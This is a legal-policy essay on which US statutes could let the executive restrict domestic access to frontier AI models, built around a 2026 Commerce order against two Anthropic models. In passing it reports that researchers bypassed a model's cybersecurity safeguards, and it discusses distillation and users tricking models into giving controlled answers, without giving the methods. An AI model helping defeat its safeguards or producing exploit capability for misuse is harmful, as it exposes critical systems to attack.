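# What legal authority lets the US executive restrict domestic access to frontier AI models

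## What counts as restricting domestic access, and where must the power come from?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce dropped the order against Anthropic on June 30, but the use of approved lists continued. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration, rather than the labs, as choosing which companies got new models.

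Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Congress has passed no law on who may use them, so the executive branch (the President and the departments under the President) has to rely on older statutes, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys these and other laws and concludes that they do not add up to a full system for tracking and licensing AI, though several could support parts of one. Most of the present dispute is about how much these laws could do when the user is inside the United States.

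An executive act restricts domestic access when it keeps a person or company in the United States from using a model that the developer would otherwise have let them use. This definition covers much more than bans, and its exact scope depends on what "using a model" means.

### Holding a model and using one

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights and the model's architecture, which determines how those numbers are combined, make up the whole working system. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back.

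Most customers of Anthropic or OpenAI have only hosted access, meaning that they send a prompt over the internet and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. This matters legally because much of the older law deals with things that change hands, and in hosted access only text does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) accordingly treats training a model, releasing its weights and providing access through the developer's servers as separate points where a government might step in.

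Hosted access also makes control easy in practice, because the government has to reach only one company, which can close the service within hours. Anthropic received the June 12 letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and announced the same day that it was removing both models.

The government can restrict access to a model by limiting its release or by limiting who may use it. For example, a rule requiring a month of testing before launch limits release for all customers alike, while a rule that lets banks use the model before everyone else favors some customers. A testing rule needs a reason to think the model is dangerous. A rule that favors some customers also needs a reason to think they are safer or more deserving than others. In either case, the government usually deals only with the developer, so people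 who lose access get no order or notice.

Export control law distinguishes US persons from foreign persons, based more on legal status than location. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, certain protected persons such as refugees, and firms incorporated in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. An Indian engineer in San Jose on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, while an Indian colleague with a green card is a US person. Giving the first engineer controlled technology legally counts as an export to India, even if the technology never leaves California. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is the main way export control law applies inside American offices.

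The June 12 letter concerned only foreign persons, but US citizens lost the models too because Anthropic could not check nationality. That may not happen again. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider their own nationality checks. Once those checks work, an order about foreign persons will no longer cut off citizens, and the government will need a law that covers citizens if it wants to keep a model from them.

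### Statute or Constitution

The executive can punish a company for disobeying a command only if the command rests on an act of Congress or a power that the Constitution gives the President directly. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order cited no specific statute and relied in general terms on the Constitution, the laws of the United States and Truman's position as Commander in Chief. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

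Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." He found no such power in either. Two statutes did allow seizures of property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was the DPA, whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures to settle labor emergencies. Black held that the President's constitutional command of the armed forces does not include taking private property at home to keep production going, and that his duty to execute the laws implies that someone else makes them.

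Lawyers now rely at least as much on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted presidential acts into three groups, a scheme he called "somewhat over-simplified." When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the President's authority is at its maximum, and the burden of persuasion rests heavily on any challenger. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight" and can rely only on the powers of the office itself. When the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no power to act on the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had set its own procedures for taking over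 plants and Truman had used none of them.

The twilight zone has never become much clearer. Coenen and Sullivan, in *The Elusive Zone of Twilight*, discuss how courts resolve cases by shortcuts through precedent, or dismiss them as unfit for a court to decide, without ruling on the zone itself. Jackson more or less predicted this when he wrote that the outcome there would depend more on events than on legal theory.

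Commerce claimed to be acting with Congress's permission. Its June 12 letter rested on a section of ECRA and a regulation about foreign military intelligence, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the statute covers the case, the government is in the strongest position Jackson described, so most of the argument is about what particular statutes mean. If the statutes don't reach far enough, the harder constitutional question is whether Congress was silent about the power, which would put the case in Jackson's "zone of twilight," or refused to grant it.

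Critics can say that Congress wrote detailed statutes with deliberate limits, as it had for seizures, and that going past a limit defies Congress. The government can answer that Congress cannot have refused a power over a kind of product it had not yet seen. It can also quote Jackson, who would allow the "widest latitude" to the President's command power when it is used against the outside world, which includes hostile foreign hackers. But Jackson denied the same indulgence to power "turned inward," and a citizen's subscription is plainly domestic commerce. The government's best reply is that Jackson was writing about a labor dispute, not software that can find unknown flaws in power grids and banks. *Youngstown* does not settle that point, but it does require the government to name a source of power other than urgency.

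An executive order cannot supply the missing authority, because it only directs the people who work for the President. Where a statute already lets the Secretary of Commerce license exports, an order may direct how the Secretary does it, but it cannot give the Secretary a power over a private company that no law provides. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary government review of the most capable models. It opens with the same general appeal to the Constitution and the laws that Truman used, and names no statute as its source. Presidents often use that formula, and it causes no problem here because the order commands only federal agencies and disclaims any mandatory licensing. But an official could not use the order to fine a developer for skipping the review.

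Nine months before the Anthropic letter, Mark and Scher concluded that no agency had the authority to restrict either the publication of weights or hosted access, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. The Institute for Law & AI is more inclined to think that parts of existing law, including export controls, could be used. Both agree that a general licensing system needs a new statute.

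### An order, a purchasing condition and a request

How much law the government needs depends on the form the limit takes.

An order backed by penalties needs the most legal authority. The June 12 letter was such an order because it told Anthropic that it now needed a license, and willfully exporting without a required license is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act. If the statute does not cover the transaction, there is no offense and the letter has no force, regardless of the danger that prompted it.

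The government has more freedom as a customer. Within the procurement statutes and the Constitution, it may decide what it buys and on what terms. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, but it can still come under heavy pressure. According to Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the Pentagon threatened to remove the company from the defense supply chain or compel it under the Defense Production Act unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for using Claude by 5:01 p.m. on February 27, 2026. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in Washington and California. However that dispute ends, a purchasing condition binds only those who want the government's business and gives the government no power over a citizen who buys Claude with their own money.

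The government needs almost no legal authority to make a request, since anyone may ask. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first users were around 20 companies.

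Accounts differ somewhat on who chose those companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration would get access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also described government clearance, but relayed OpenAI's account that it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI itself said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. This matters because excluding everyone else was partly the government's act if officials held a veto, but OpenAI's if they only commented.

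The force of a request also depends on the threat behind it, a fair example of the gap Jackson described between a president's "paper powers" and "real powers." OpenAI got its request just after Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market with one letter. HSF Kramer argued that the prospect of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of a nominally voluntary review. The administration can point out that OpenAI called its own decision voluntary and expected to release the models widely within weeks. A practical test of whether a request was really an order is what would have happened to a company that refused, but so far there is little public evidence on that.

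### Four test cases

Abstract claims about "access" tend to blur the differences between people, so it helps to test each law against the same four people.

Case A is a US citizen at home in Ohio who wants to buy hosted access to a frontier model for ordinary work.

Case B is a foreign engineer on a work visa in California whose employer uses the model. The closest real example is Anthropic's own foreign staff. The June 12 letter covered them, but the June 26 letter exempted them for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of the organizations it listed, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

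Case C, a US firm with developers in Canada, also has a real example. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the government in Washington on June 23, describing the harm in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable, and existential," as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The firm is a US person and its developers are foreign persons, so a single subscription serves both.

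Case D is a US security firm, owned and staffed by citizens, that wants early access to a model good at finding software flaws. Its main rival is on the early-access list, but the firm is not.

Export control law gives the government at least a starting point in B and C, because both involve a foreign person and C also involves a border. This is true even if critics are right that a reply from a server is not an export.

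Case A has neither. The buyer is a US person, the seller is a US company and the service never leaves the country, so the government would need a law that covers sales between Americans. It could argue that any widely sold model will reach foreign adversaries through stolen accounts or resale, and that only a general restriction would be secure. That is plausible as a security argument, but reading export law this way would turn a power over exports into a power over nearly all domestic trade in the same goods, and a court would want to see where Congress had agreed to that.

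Case D has the same difficulty, and the government must also explain why it may choose between two American companies. Anthropic said in June that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It is odd for a license rule about foreign persons to involve approving US organizations. The government has also published no criteria for making that choice. In September 2026, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies badly wanted to become a "trusted partner," the administration's term for an organization with early access, but that nobody outside the administration knew how the program worked.

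The government's best answer in D is that it excluded no one, since developers have always picked their early testers. In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose to let only a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government users try Mythos, and a firm that missed out had no complaint against the government. The firm in D would have to show that this time officials chose the testers, and the developer and the White House hold the correspondence that could prove it.

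## Can export control law reach the use of a model inside the United States?

The deemed export rule extends export control law to American offices, but the law gives the government much less power over a sale from one American to another. ECRA and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set these limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the EAR under ECRA and grants export licenses.

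BIS can rewrite the EAR but has to stay within the statute. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these rules show how much of its legal authority the agency has used, not the limits of that authority. A company may therefore be right that the EAR does not cover hosted access today, but a later rule could cover it.

### The powers Congress granted

The main grant of export control authority, in the U.S. Code section titled *Authority of the President*, has two parts. The first directs the President to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items subject to US jurisdiction. The second covers US persons' activities related to certain weapons and foreign services, even if no item moves.

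The first part depends on the definitions that open the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. An item is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item." Exporting an item includes sending it out of the country in any manner. It also includes releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A reexport generally moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country," so a transfer within the United States does not qualify.

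A company in San Francisco that sells model access to a citizen in Ohio does none of the things the statute lists as exports. Some of the statute's text does help the government. Congress wrote that exporting "includes" the listed acts, which leaves room for others. It also told the President to prevent unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons both inside and outside the United States, and to apply controls whatever the nature of the underlying transaction, so a developer gains little by arguing that it sold a subscription rather than software. But all of this text is about exports and foreign persons. If "export" already covered a domestic sale between citizens, Congress would have had no reason to limit "in-country transfers" to transfers within foreign countries.

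BIS lists "all items in the United States" among the things subject to the EAR, but it cautions that this status does not by itself create a license requirement. The status means only that BIS already has jurisdiction over an item when someone sends it abroad or reveals it to a foreign person.

The power over activities covers what US persons do, wherever those persons are, relating to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services." The last item covered only foreign military intelligence services until December 2022, when Congress added "security, or" to the phrase. For this purpose a US person includes anyone in the United States. The engineer on a work visa in Case B is therefore a US person under the rules on what she does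 for a foreign service, although she is a foreign person under the rules on what technology someone shows her.

Commerce could use this power to stop a developer from running a model for a Chinese intelligence agency, even if hosted access is purely a service and not an export. It is probably ECRA's strongest basis for controlling hosted access itself, but it is narrow. Congress wrote "specific," and an order covering every foreigner, or every customer, is hard to connect to any particular intelligence service. That remains a problem even if the government argues that any open sign-up page will end up serving some foreign agents, so that running one "relates to" their services.

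### What a foreign person has to receive

Under the EAR, a deemed export can occur when a foreign person who is in the United States receives technology or source code, whether by a release or by someone "otherwise transferring" it. The rule leaves out object code. Source code is a program as a programmer writes it, and object code is the version a machine runs. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

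A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily teach anyone how to build it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Three commenters asked BIS to specify that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear.

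This rule easily covers an Anthropic researcher who can open the weights file. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But he adds that a control on weights alone would miss ordinary users, who have only hosted access. It would restrict the developer's own foreign staff, possibly including the people needed to fix the flaws that worried the government.

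The government could also argue that hosted access is a transfer even if it reveals nothing. A commenter in 2016 found the phrase "otherwise transferring" confusing, and BIS kept it because releases are only a subset of transfers. Congress later used "release or transfer" in ECRA. But a release and a transfer both require technology or source code to pass to the foreign person, and a customer who types a question and reads an answer has not received the model.

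### BIS's own record on hosted software

For years BIS told companies that this kind of service was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a January 2009 advisory opinion said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Several opinions treated hosted software the same way. If a company let foreign users work remotely with commercial software on a US server, BIS saw no export as long as the users could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Hosted access to Claude or GPT looks much like this.

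BIS can revise these opinions, and it has a reasonable basis for doing so because it issued them before hosted software could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Still, a developer reading them in early 2026 had no reason to suspect that an ordinary foreign subscriber needed a license.

In the 2016 rule, BIS added that the EAR do not control services as such, with two narrow exceptions. These were help that US persons give to missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and the servicing of items involved in a violation. The EAR now also cover some support for military intelligence. Developers can cite this statement, but it gives them limited help because BIS said in the same passage that it regulates the export of items whether or not a service comes with them. Providing a service therefore does not excuse passing controlled technology to a foreign person.

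The special rules for encryption software are better evidence against the government. In them, BIS defined an export to include making software "available for transfer outside the United States," unless the person offering it takes adequate precautions. BIS therefore knew how to regulate availability and chose to do so for one kind of software, and even that rule concerns people who can obtain a copy.

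The government might argue that access to a hosted model falls under the rule on software keys, which BIS controls in the same way as the software they unlock. A business that connects its own programs to a hosted model receives a key, a string of characters that identifies its account. Read literally, the rule covers keys that give users "the ability to use" software. But it also calls them software license keys, and a license key usually unlocks a copy that the customer runs. An account key only lets the customer send requests to a copy that the developer runs. The argument isn't frivolous, but it would create a licensing problem for nearly every online service with a password, a result BIS's opinions had avoided.

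In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreign persons' remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered foreign use of American-hosted software. The bill had not become law when Commerce sent its June 12 letter. The vote is awkward for the government, but one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power the executive already has. Even if enacted, the bill would not reach a US citizen using a model inside the United States, because it concerns foreign access.

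### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's case rests largely on what customers can extract from a hosted model. One risk is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have copied capabilities from its models this way. Commerce can argue that if a rival can rebuild much of a model through its public interface, access to the interface amounts to access to the technology.

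This is a fair description of the security problem, but as a reading of the EAR it conflicts with the object code exclusion, as the Harvard Law Review essay argues. A determined engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat that possibility as making object code a release under the deemed export rule. The essay does not discuss that this exclusion covers only foreign persons inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an export, like sending any other software. The comparison with object code therefore helps the engineer in California more than a user in Canada, though the developer does not hand over object code in either case.

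Distillation also depends on volume. A laboratory that has collected millions of answers to train a competing model has received something valuable, which Commerce could plausibly treat as technology. The same is not true of a lawyer's assistant who asks for help with a contract, so the argument supports action against the laboratory much better than a rule covering both customers.

Rozenshtein's other argument avoids the problem by focusing on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Technology includes information needed to develop or use items covered by the EAR, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool may therefore be controlled technology. This argument needs no new theory of release, because the user receives the answer, and a written exchange is one of the two ways a release occurs.

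The same reasoning goes further for code, because deemed exports cover source code as well as technology, and coding is one of the main uses of frontier models. If a model writes a new program for an Indian engineer in San Jose, someone has, on a literal reading, released source code to a foreign person. This usually has no practical effect, since most ordinary software needs no license for most destinations. But the literal reading gives Commerce a textual basis for controlling particular kinds of generated code.

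Export control law is a poor basis for closing a whole model to foreigners, though. The EAR does not cover information that is not technology, which includes most of what people ask a model for, such as a summary of a lease. It does not cover published knowledge that a model repeats, either. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so access to a model that might produce them looks like the "potential access" BIS had excluded. Rozenshtein himself thinks a blanket ban on foreign access would need a preventive justification, that the developer's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers. That depends on facts about the particular model's safeguards, which Anthropic and the government disputed in June.

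There is also some doubt about who makes the release when a user tricks a model into giving a controlled answer. In 2016 BIS concluded that a hacker who breaks into a database of technology causes the release, and that the person who stored the data is an unwitting victim unless they conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. A developer could claim the same protection against a customer who defeats its filters. The comparison is imperfect, because the developer's own system writes the answer on request, whereas a database only holds what someone put there. BIS could also fairly say that a developer warned about a specific weakness is no longer unwitting.

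### Published software and the abandoned control on weights

Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once someone makes them available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. BIS's examples include posting on a public website and subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exclusion a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the regulations, because anyone could subscribe to Fable.

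The argument looks weak for a hosted model. Unlike journal subscribers, who receive the journal itself, Fable subscribers receive only the model's answers, and Anthropic keeps the weights secret. The exclusion for published material covers weights that a developer posts for anyone to download, and information in an answer that was already public, but it does not cover a model that is kept secret. BIS also partly decides what the exclusion covers. It has kept controls on certain published encryption software and on files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, and it might try to do the same with downloadable weights.

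BIS once expressly controlled model weights. In the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list. BIS also claimed jurisdiction under the rule over such weights made abroad with controlled chips, whatever their destination.

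Accounts differ on how this control ended. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), on May 13 BIS only began the rescission, telling its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promising a formal notice later. Eleven months afterward, the EAR still contained the provision on foreign-made weights. BIS did not formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule, including the list entry for weights, until it issued a new rule on chips on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

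When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still included a control on model weights, but the government had promised not to enforce it. That entry has since been repealed. The repeal removed a ready-made rule but not the government's underlying power over weights. Weights are still items, and unlisted items stay subject to the EAR in a residual category, so sending weights abroad is still an export. BIS can also require a license for an unlisted item by sending one company a private notice known as an is-informed letter. Restoring the entry would not settle the dispute over hosted access, because the entry covered only weights.

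### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The new rule is the closest BIS has come to regulating remote use. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in third countries, which let them use chips they could not buy. BIS (2026) said the rule brings protections on remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipment.

The rule does not define remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires a license to export advanced chips, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country when the party knows they will go into a data center serving companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies above a set amount of computing power. If a data center abroad starts serving such companies later, that change of use can also require a license.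 Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Wiley reads the rule as materially narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

BIS named no statute in its press release. In a rule on another subject a year earlier, BIS (2025) called ECRA the legal basis for its principal authorities and cited section 4812 for its power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The design of the chip rule fits that power well, because BIS attaches a condition about who may benefit from a chip when the chip crosses a border or changes its use inside a foreign country.

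This reasoning applies only partly to models. If a developer wants to copy its weights to servers in Singapore, the copying is an export, and BIS could license it on condition that certain customers get no access there. BIS could then restrict hosted use without deciding that hosted use is itself an export. It could not do the same for a model running in Virginia for American customers, because the weights are not exported and BIS's power over in-country transfers covers only transfers within foreign countries. BIS also could not easily attach the condition to chips arriving from abroad, because it confirmed in 2016 that sending items to the United States is not a reexport and that the EAR do not control imports.

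Either side can also cite the rule as evidence. A developer can ask why BIS relied on chip controls if remote access was already an export. The government can answer that regulating the chips was simpler and that officials need not use every power they have.

### The four cases under ECRA

In Case C, the San Jose firm's developers use the model from Canada, so the answers leave the United States. An answer that contains software or technology is an item, and sending it to Canada is an export even without the deemed export rule. Case C is therefore the easiest of the four for the government. Even here, the export is the particular answer, and Commerce would still need a reason to require a license for sending a legal software company's code to an ally.

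The engineer in Case B is in California, so only the deemed export rule applies. If she works for the developer and handles the weights, Commerce has a strong legal basis. If she is a customer's employee who reads ordinary answers, the government has to persuade a court that access itself is a release or transfer, contrary to what BIS has said since 2009. If the answers contain source code or controlled know-how, there is probably a release, but it may be her employer's rather than the developer's, at least where the employer, a US firm, receives the answers and passes them to her.

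Case A involves no foreign person. Under the EAR, no export takes place when one person in the United States sends technology or software to another who is not a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that this holds "regardless of the means or route of the transmission," so it makes no difference if the connection passes through a foreign country. The citizen in Ohio also does nothing for a foreign weapons program or intelligence service. Commerce could act if the citizen were buying access for a foreign laboratory, because helping someone else violate the rules is itself a violation. The risk that some American customers may do this is a reason to pursue those who do, but ECRA does not appear to let Commerce cut off everyone else.

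The result is the same in Case D. The security firm is a US company with US owners and staff, so giving it the model is not an export. ECRA has no test for deciding which of two American firms should get a tool first, and its definition of a foreign person excludes any company incorporated in the United States, whoever owns it. If the firm sold its findings to a foreign security service, Commerce could regulate that activity, but it would have to treat the rival on the early-access list the same way.

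Both A and D can still lose access in practice if a developer cannot tell its customers apart and shuts everyone out, as happened in June. ECRA offers some support for calling this excessive, because it declares a US policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the effect on the economy. The government can reply that a statement of policy is not binding, and that every export rule burdens Americans. But the encryption rules show that less burdensome methods exist. For some encryption products that people download, BIS accepts address checks, a notice about export controls and a promise from the recipient, without requiring proof of citizenship.

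Nationality checks by the developer would protect the Ohio buyer, but the security firm is more exposed. If it hires one analyst on a work visa, it becomes partly a Case B. If the order against foreign users is valid, the firm will then need either a license or a way to separate that analyst from everyone else. Many American technology companies employ people on work visas, so a valid order could give Commerce a good deal of influence over domestic firms even without power over domestic sales.

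## Was the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lawful?

Even if hosted access counts as an export, Commerce may require a license for it only on grounds that ECRA or the EAR provide. In the June 12 letter, Commerce relied on section 4817(b)(1), an ECRA provision on emerging technology, and section 744.22(b), an EAR provision on foreign military intelligence. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, so they never argued these grounds in court. The letter probably went further than either provision allows, although Commerce could have defended a narrower one.

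### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

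Within three days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein relays this account, in which the administration turned to export control reluctantly and as a last resort.

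In a June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), while Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The requirement was to last until BIS replaced or rescinded it, and Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal. Instead, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night.

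Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter removing the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time." Fable stayed under the full requirement.

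The June 12 letter had never required a license to serve a US person, so the June 26 exemption legally affected the listed American organizations only with respect to their foreign employees. In practice, it determined which Americans regained access to Mythos, because Anthropic had cut off all users and now restored the model to the organizations on the approved list.

The third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It said it had also promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, faster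 warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Changed circumstances, such as a new diversion risk, could justify a new letter, but the condition about broken commitments is harder to defend. Hiding an attack by foreign hackers would be relevant to diversion, but refusing to help write an industry standard would not, and neither provision Commerce cited covers a company that merely stops cooperating.

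### How dangerous was Fable?

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Anthropic said the only evidence it had received was verbal and described a narrow way around the safeguards that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. It later tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same flaws. Sacks considered the result far more serious, calling it the "operability of a cyber weapon."

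These accounts partly concern different things. Anthropic was describing what the reported technique had exposed, while officials also had reason to worry about what the underlying model could do if someone completely bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's own claims support that concern, because it says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had already found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

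Evidence that Fable gave the public those abilities is much weaker. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the letter. Commerce could answer that strong safeguards can still fail, and that a foreign spy agency would need only one failure.

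### How an is-informed letter works

Exporters usually work out for themselves whether they need a license, based on whether BIS has put the item on its control list, where the item is going and what they know about the buyer. BIS can bypass this by sending one company a letter that requires a license for particular transactions. The requirement binds the company at once, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comment first. Section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA provides for these individual notices, and various EAR sections, including 744.22, set out the risks that can justify one.

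BIS has often used these letters to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In 2022 it wrote to chip companies shortly before publishing its October 7 rule on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received letters about sales to China in 2025. That May, BIS also sent letters affecting chip design software, certain chemicals and machinery, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

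Sending a letter to a single company was therefore normal, but the scope of this one was unusual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often used the letters on chips to require licenses for dealings with particular buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) reports that BIS guidance issued that year told recipients to seek a license before exporting to the foreign users BIS had identified. Lutnick identified no buyers, and Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or end use, "without precedent." The order could still be lawful, but Commerce cannot defend it by pointing to long practice.

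### Section 4817 and the missing identification

Section 4817, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, first requires several agencies, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would stop it from spreading. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

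The Secretary of Commerce then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." The Secretary can do this by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." This phrase is the government's best textual support, because Congress named the tool that Lutnick used. But interim controls apply to technology that the agencies have already identified, so they let Commerce act before it writes a regulation without excusing it from the identification.

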